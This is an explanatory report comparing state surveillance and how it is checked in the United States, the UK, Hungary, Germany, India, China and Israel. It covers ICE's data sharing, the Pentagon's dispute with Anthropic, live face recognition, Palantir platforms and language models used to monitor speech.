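The IRS matched 47,289 people for ICE. In February 2026 it told a court that it had mistakenly added address information for fewer than 5% of them, but a federal judge found that it had broken the law about 42,695 times, or in roughly 90% of the matches (Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE* (2026)). The figures probably differ because the judge applied a stricter test of what ICE had to supply before it could receive any information.

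The courts did not all agree. In February an appeals panel in Washington refused to stop the sharing in a parallel case, reasoning that the privacy law did not cover the information at issue. But the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* notes that the panel was not considering how the IRS had actually shared the data. On 8 September another panel of the same court did consider this, and kept the block in place (FedScoop). Judge Cornelia Pillard called the government's argument that the block hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court."

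The Medicaid case shows how hard it is to enforce a partial limit on data sharing. More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general sued over ICE's access to Medicaid records, which cover about 79 million people. Judge Vince Chhabria let ICE use some of the data but warned in April 2026 that it would lose access if officials kept sharing records of citizens and legal immigrants. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that in January officials had already improperly sent ICE data about millions of people, which ICE then passed to Palantir. Palantir says it has deleted the file. The public found out in July because the states' lawyers could demand government documents, which few individual patients could have done.

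### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

Agencies can also buy personal data. Many phone apps record their users' locations and sell the data to brokers, who resell it. The records usually contain a device number instead of a name, but a phone that spends most nights at one address and most weekdays at another is easy to link to its owner. Agencies have taken the view that the Supreme Court's warrant rule for phone companies' records does not cover data that any company can buy.

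Oversight has slowed this practice without ending it. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they used purchased location data. ICE said afterwards that it had stopped, but in 2025 it bought access to Webloc, another location tool. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. People can hardly object themselves, because no one tells them that an agency has bought their records.

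### Monitoring activists, and towns that cancel their cameras

Immigration enforcement can turn into surveillance of political opponents. When federal agents arrived in large numbers in Minnesota, residents used social media and messaging groups to track the agents and protest against them. Vesteinsson reports that federal law enforcement monitored these activists and prosecuted online journalists who covered the protests.

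The Department of Homeland Security sent technology companies subpoenas, which its officials can issue without a judge, for the names behind accounts that reported where ICE was operating. The government says it is protecting its agents from obstruction and harassment, and some people have threatened agents. In several cases the department withdrew the subpoena after the account holder went to court, so the company disclosed nothing and the judge never had to decide whether such subpoenas are legal.

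Local governments have stopped some surveillance more directly. Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras whose records police forces across the country can share. After journalists reported in 2025 that officers had searched the network for immigration cases, several cities ended their contracts. In October 2026 the head of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying the cameras, according to Crow's Nest's news digest *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The digest also links to a report that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County had told police to watch for suspicious behaviour among people who oppose Flock at council meetings.

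### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-known American dispute over AI surveillance concerns the possible use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, for mass surveillance of Americans. Nobody has shown that this happened. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 under contracts that allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the defence department used the model.

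In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If he was right about the law, a contract limited to lawful uses already prohibited it, and Anthropic's clause against it added nothing. Amodei (2026) argues in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that much of this surveillance is legal because the law has not caught up with AI. An agency could lawfully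 buy the movement and browsing records of a million people and use a model to build a profile of each one.

Experts disagreed about how likely this was. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for this, given the legal restrictions. Matthew Guariglia, who studies police surveillance, said that agencies tend to build the infrastructure first and find uses later. The history of purchased location data supports Guariglia's point, but it is not evidence about the Pentagon's plans for Claude.

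Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, with a narrow definition of supply chain risk | A 2018 procurement law, with a broader one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To make a public example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
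| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In Washington, the majority read the 2018 law as covering any supplier that shapes a product in a way that could deny the military its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

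The Washington designation therefore stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also had alternatives, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

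Supporters of both sides dislike leaving this to companies. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations, which publicly accountable officials should decide. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF welcomes the California ruling but objects that Congress has left people's privacy to closed-door contract negotiations. A company's refusal is also a weak institutional constraint, because the government can buy from someone else.

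### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police use software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts. If the software finds a match, a nearby officer decides whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes everyone else's face data, so it does not build a record of who walked past.

| | People scanned | Arrests | People scanned per arrest |
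| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All deployments, year to September 2025 | 3.1 million | 962 | about 3,300 |
| Croydon pilot, six months | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |

The first row comes from the force's own annual report, which also lists ten false alerts for the year. That false alert rate is far below the one the National Physical Laboratory measured at its recommended setting, but the police use a stricter setting. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is worrying, though ten cases are too few to measure bias.

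The second row comes from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In Croydon the police fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture and monitored them remotely, while officers on the ground made the arrests. One person arrested was a registered sex offender who later received a two-year prison sentence. We can't tell from the count how many of the 173 arrests the police would have made anyway.

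The head of London's police, Mark Rowley, says policing will fail unless it keeps pace with criminals' technology (AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). Fixed cameras are due on Oxford Street in December 2026. In November the force began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld face recognition devices. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) criticises the devices for scanning people without their consent. Police forces also run face recognition searches on older footage, sometimes using databases built for other purposes. Big Brother Watch and Privacy International reported in 2025 that searches of the passport photo database had risen from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023.

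No judge approves the watchlists, and Parliament has not passed a law specifically on face recognition. Campaigners want the police to stop using it until Parliament does. A court has intervened once, in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and resumed use in 2022.

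### Hungary's protest ban and Germany's Palantir contracts

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament targeted Budapest's annual Pride march by banning events that breach its "child protection" law, which restricts the depiction of homosexuality to minors. Parliament also let police use face recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence, including attending a banned event, which carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

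The ban failed in its first big test. Budapest's mayor declared the march a city event, and somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 people came in June 2025, many more than usual. The police announced they would not fine the participants, though prosecutors later charged the mayor. Face recognition could probably have identified thousands of marchers, but fining them ten months before an election would have been very unpopular.

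Viktor Orbán's government lost that election in April 2026. Joshi credits the result partly to people who exposed corruption and found ways around state-controlled media. The ministers who had pushed for the ban lost office, but the police kept their face-matching system, which dates from a 2015 law and would outlast a repeal of the protest rules. Carrozza and colleagues argue more generally that once a government has tied face recognition to a national identity database, removing it is hard, whoever is in power.

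New leaders can still change a lot. Vesteinsson found that Bangladesh had the largest improvement in internet freedom for the second year in a row, after protesters forced out Sheikh Hasina, whose government had censored and spied on its critics.

German police also use Palantir. Since 2017, a Palantir platform in the state of Hesse has linked police files on cases, suspects, witnesses and vehicles, which officers previously had to search one by one. Officials credit it with helping to investigate terrorist plots and gangs that blow up cash machines.

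In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse's law on automated police data analysis was unconstitutional. The judges accepted that police may use data-analysis software, but said the law set too low a threshold for using it. Someone who had once reported a stolen bicycle or witnessed a crime could turn up in a search for suspects. The court let Hesse keep using its system under restrictions until the state passed a new law, which it did that year. The court also struck down a similar law in Hamburg before police there had started to use it.

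German states continued to adopt the software after the ruling. Bavaria began using its own version in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg's parliament authorised one in 2025, after the police had signed the contract. In 2023, however, the federal interior ministry dropped a plan to give Palantir's software to the federal police. Palantir supplies both the Hesse system and ICE's case system, which do broadly similar work. A German court set conditions for the analysis itself, whereas American courts have mostly considered whether particular records may enter the system.

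### India's police and the missing children

Delhi's police acquired face recognition in 2018, after a court told them to do more to find missing children. That year they told the same court that the software was only about 2% accurate. In 2020 they used it to investigate that February's riots in the city, in which more than 50 people died, most of them Muslim. The home minister told parliament that software had identified over 1,100 people by comparing footage with voter, driving licence and other government records. Critics accused the police of targeting Muslims and peaceful protesters.

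The police had a strong reason to look for killers and plenty of footage, but their bar for a match is low. In 2022, Delhi's police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that they treat a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. Comparing one face with millions of licence photographs at that threshold will produce many lookalikes, and an innocent person then has to explain the resemblance.

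India's central government also runs NATGRID, a network that lets security agencies search travel, bank, phone and other records at once. The government built it after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, officially to prevent terrorism. Officials approve the searches, and the people whose records are searched are not told.

Court challenges have sometimes stopped a project before it began. In 2018 India's information ministry invited bids for a "social media communication hub" that would have monitored posts and emails in every district. An opposition politician challenged it in the Supreme Court, where a judge said it would be like creating a surveillance state. The government withdrew the plan within weeks. Systems already in use have proved harder to stop. In 2022 an activist whom Hyderabad police had photographed during a lockdown asked a state court to stop the city's use of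 face recognition, and the court had still not ruled three years later.

### China, where the state corrects itself

Police in Xinjiang use a platform that combines data on Uyghurs and tells officers to investigate people for things that are not crimes in most countries. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that these included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and having WhatsApp on a phone.

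According to leaked government documents, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges, so about two thirds of those flagged were detained within days. London's alerts also lead to arrests, but of people the police already wanted.

China says that the system prevents terrorism and that the camps taught job skills. Deadly attacks had taken place, including one that killed 31 people at a train station in Kunming in 2014. In December 2019 officials announced that all the trainees had "graduated". Researchers and former detainees report that the authorities moved many of them to prisons or factory jobs. Uyghurs have no independent court in which to challenge the flag that led to their detention.

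The Chinese state sometimes reverses itself. During the pandemic, a phone app gave everyone a colour code, and a red code meant quarantine. In June 2022 officials in Henan province turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red because they were travelling to protest about frozen savings. People across China angrily criticised the move in newspapers and on social media, and the Communist Party punished five officials. That December, as the zero-covid policy collapsed, the government shut down a related app that had recorded which cities people had visited, and the phone companies promised to delete its data.

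The Henan case resembled a democratic scandal in that punishment followed publicity. But the Party decided whether to punish anyone and how far to go, and it had no similar reason to respond to complaints from Uyghurs.

### Language models that read for the state

Intelligence agencies used to collect far more than they could read. Ball recalls that when the US National Security Agency was asked to justify collecting phone records, it could point to little more than an $8,500 donation to a Somali militant group. Language models make such collections far more useful.

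The best public evidence of governments using these models to monitor speech comes from AI companies that looked at their own users. OpenAI published two important reports in 2025:

- In February, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool that watched Western social media for posts about protests in China. The users said that its reports went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. The tool itself appeared to run on a different model, whose weights anyone can download.
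- In October, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One asked for help with a proposal to compare the travel bookings of "high-risk" Uyghurs with police records. Another wanted a tool to scan platforms such as X and TikTok for political, ethnic and religious content.

OpenAI banned the accounts, but this probably inconvenienced the users more than it stopped them. OpenAI found requests for plans and paperwork, not a working system running on its models, and the users could turn to Chinese alternatives. Threat reports also give a one-sided picture, because a company sees only its own customers and has more reason to expose a Chinese police officer than an American agency that pays for its services.

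In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on an unsecured Chinese database of 133,000 examples meant to teach a language model which posts to flag. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, as well as political satire. The model was supposed to flag posts for their meaning as well as for forbidden words.

Democracies also use AI to monitor speech, and journalists have uncovered most of what is known about it. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. That September a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech, but the ruling did not restrict the software.

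Some American police forces have tried something closer to infiltration. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired described Overwatch, a product that creates AI personas to chat with suspects online. Its sample personas included a "radicalized" protester and a child meant to catch predators. One Arizona county paid $360,000 for it and could not point to any arrests at the time. Another tried it cheaply and did not renew because it did not meet the sheriff's needs.

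Israel has used the technology on people who cannot vote in its elections. The Guardian and two partner publications reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, about 100 billion words of Arabic. They later revealed that the unit had stored huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Israel, which does face attacks, says its surveillance prevents them. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services in September 2025, and the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. V-Dem counts Israel as a democracy, but the Palestinians under this surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank have little access to the institutions that restrain surveillance elsewhere.

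### Tools, rules and uses compared

| System | Data joined | Who searches, and why | Who can object | What has been stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICE (United States) | Immigration, health, location and social media data | Agents, to find people to deport | States, campaign groups and individuals, in court | Bulk transfers of tax records |
| London | Live faces and a watchlist | Police, to arrest wanted people | Anyone, in court or to the regulator | Nothing in London; a Welsh force paused for two years |
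| Hungary | Camera images and identity photos | Police, to find petty offenders | Individuals, in court | Fines for Pride marchers |
| Hesse (Germany) | Police files | Trained officers, to investigate and prevent serious crime | Anyone affected, in the Constitutional Court | Analysis without a high enough threshold |
| Delhi (India) | Footage and government photos | Police, to find suspects | Individuals, in slow courts | Nothing lasting |
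| Xinjiang (China) | Nearly everything the state holds | Police, to find and detain potential opponents | Nobody independent | Camps officially closed, detention continued |

Democracies and autocracies differ least in the surveillance tools they use. Police in London, Delhi and Xinjiang all use facial recognition, and investigators in Hesse and at ICE search linked files with software from the same company. Police in London and Hesse combine fewer kinds of data than ICE or police in Xinjiang, but mainly because of rules or policies. A new law or contract could let them combine more.

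Three of the uses in democracies resemble things that Chinese police do. Hungary wanted to fine marchers, Delhi searched for rioters and may have swept up demonstrators, and American agencies monitored people who opposed immigration raids. The uses still differ enormously in severity, because no democracy listed here has used software to pick out thousands of its own citizens a week for detention without trial.

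The rules differ most in who can enforce them. Outsiders won something in every democracy discussed here, usually because a court, a newspaper or an opposition politician could act without the government's permission. But most of these victories were narrow. Hesse and South Wales rewrote their rules and kept using their systems, and Hyderabad never had to stop using its own. Complete cancellations mostly involved projects that had not started or contracts that a town could easily do without.

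These victories also tend to come late. The IRS began answering ICE's requests in July 2025, and by the time a judge first blocked the practice that November, the IRS had already shared the 47,289 records. A second court later barred ICE from acting on the tax data it still held, but could not undo anything agents had already done with the addresses.
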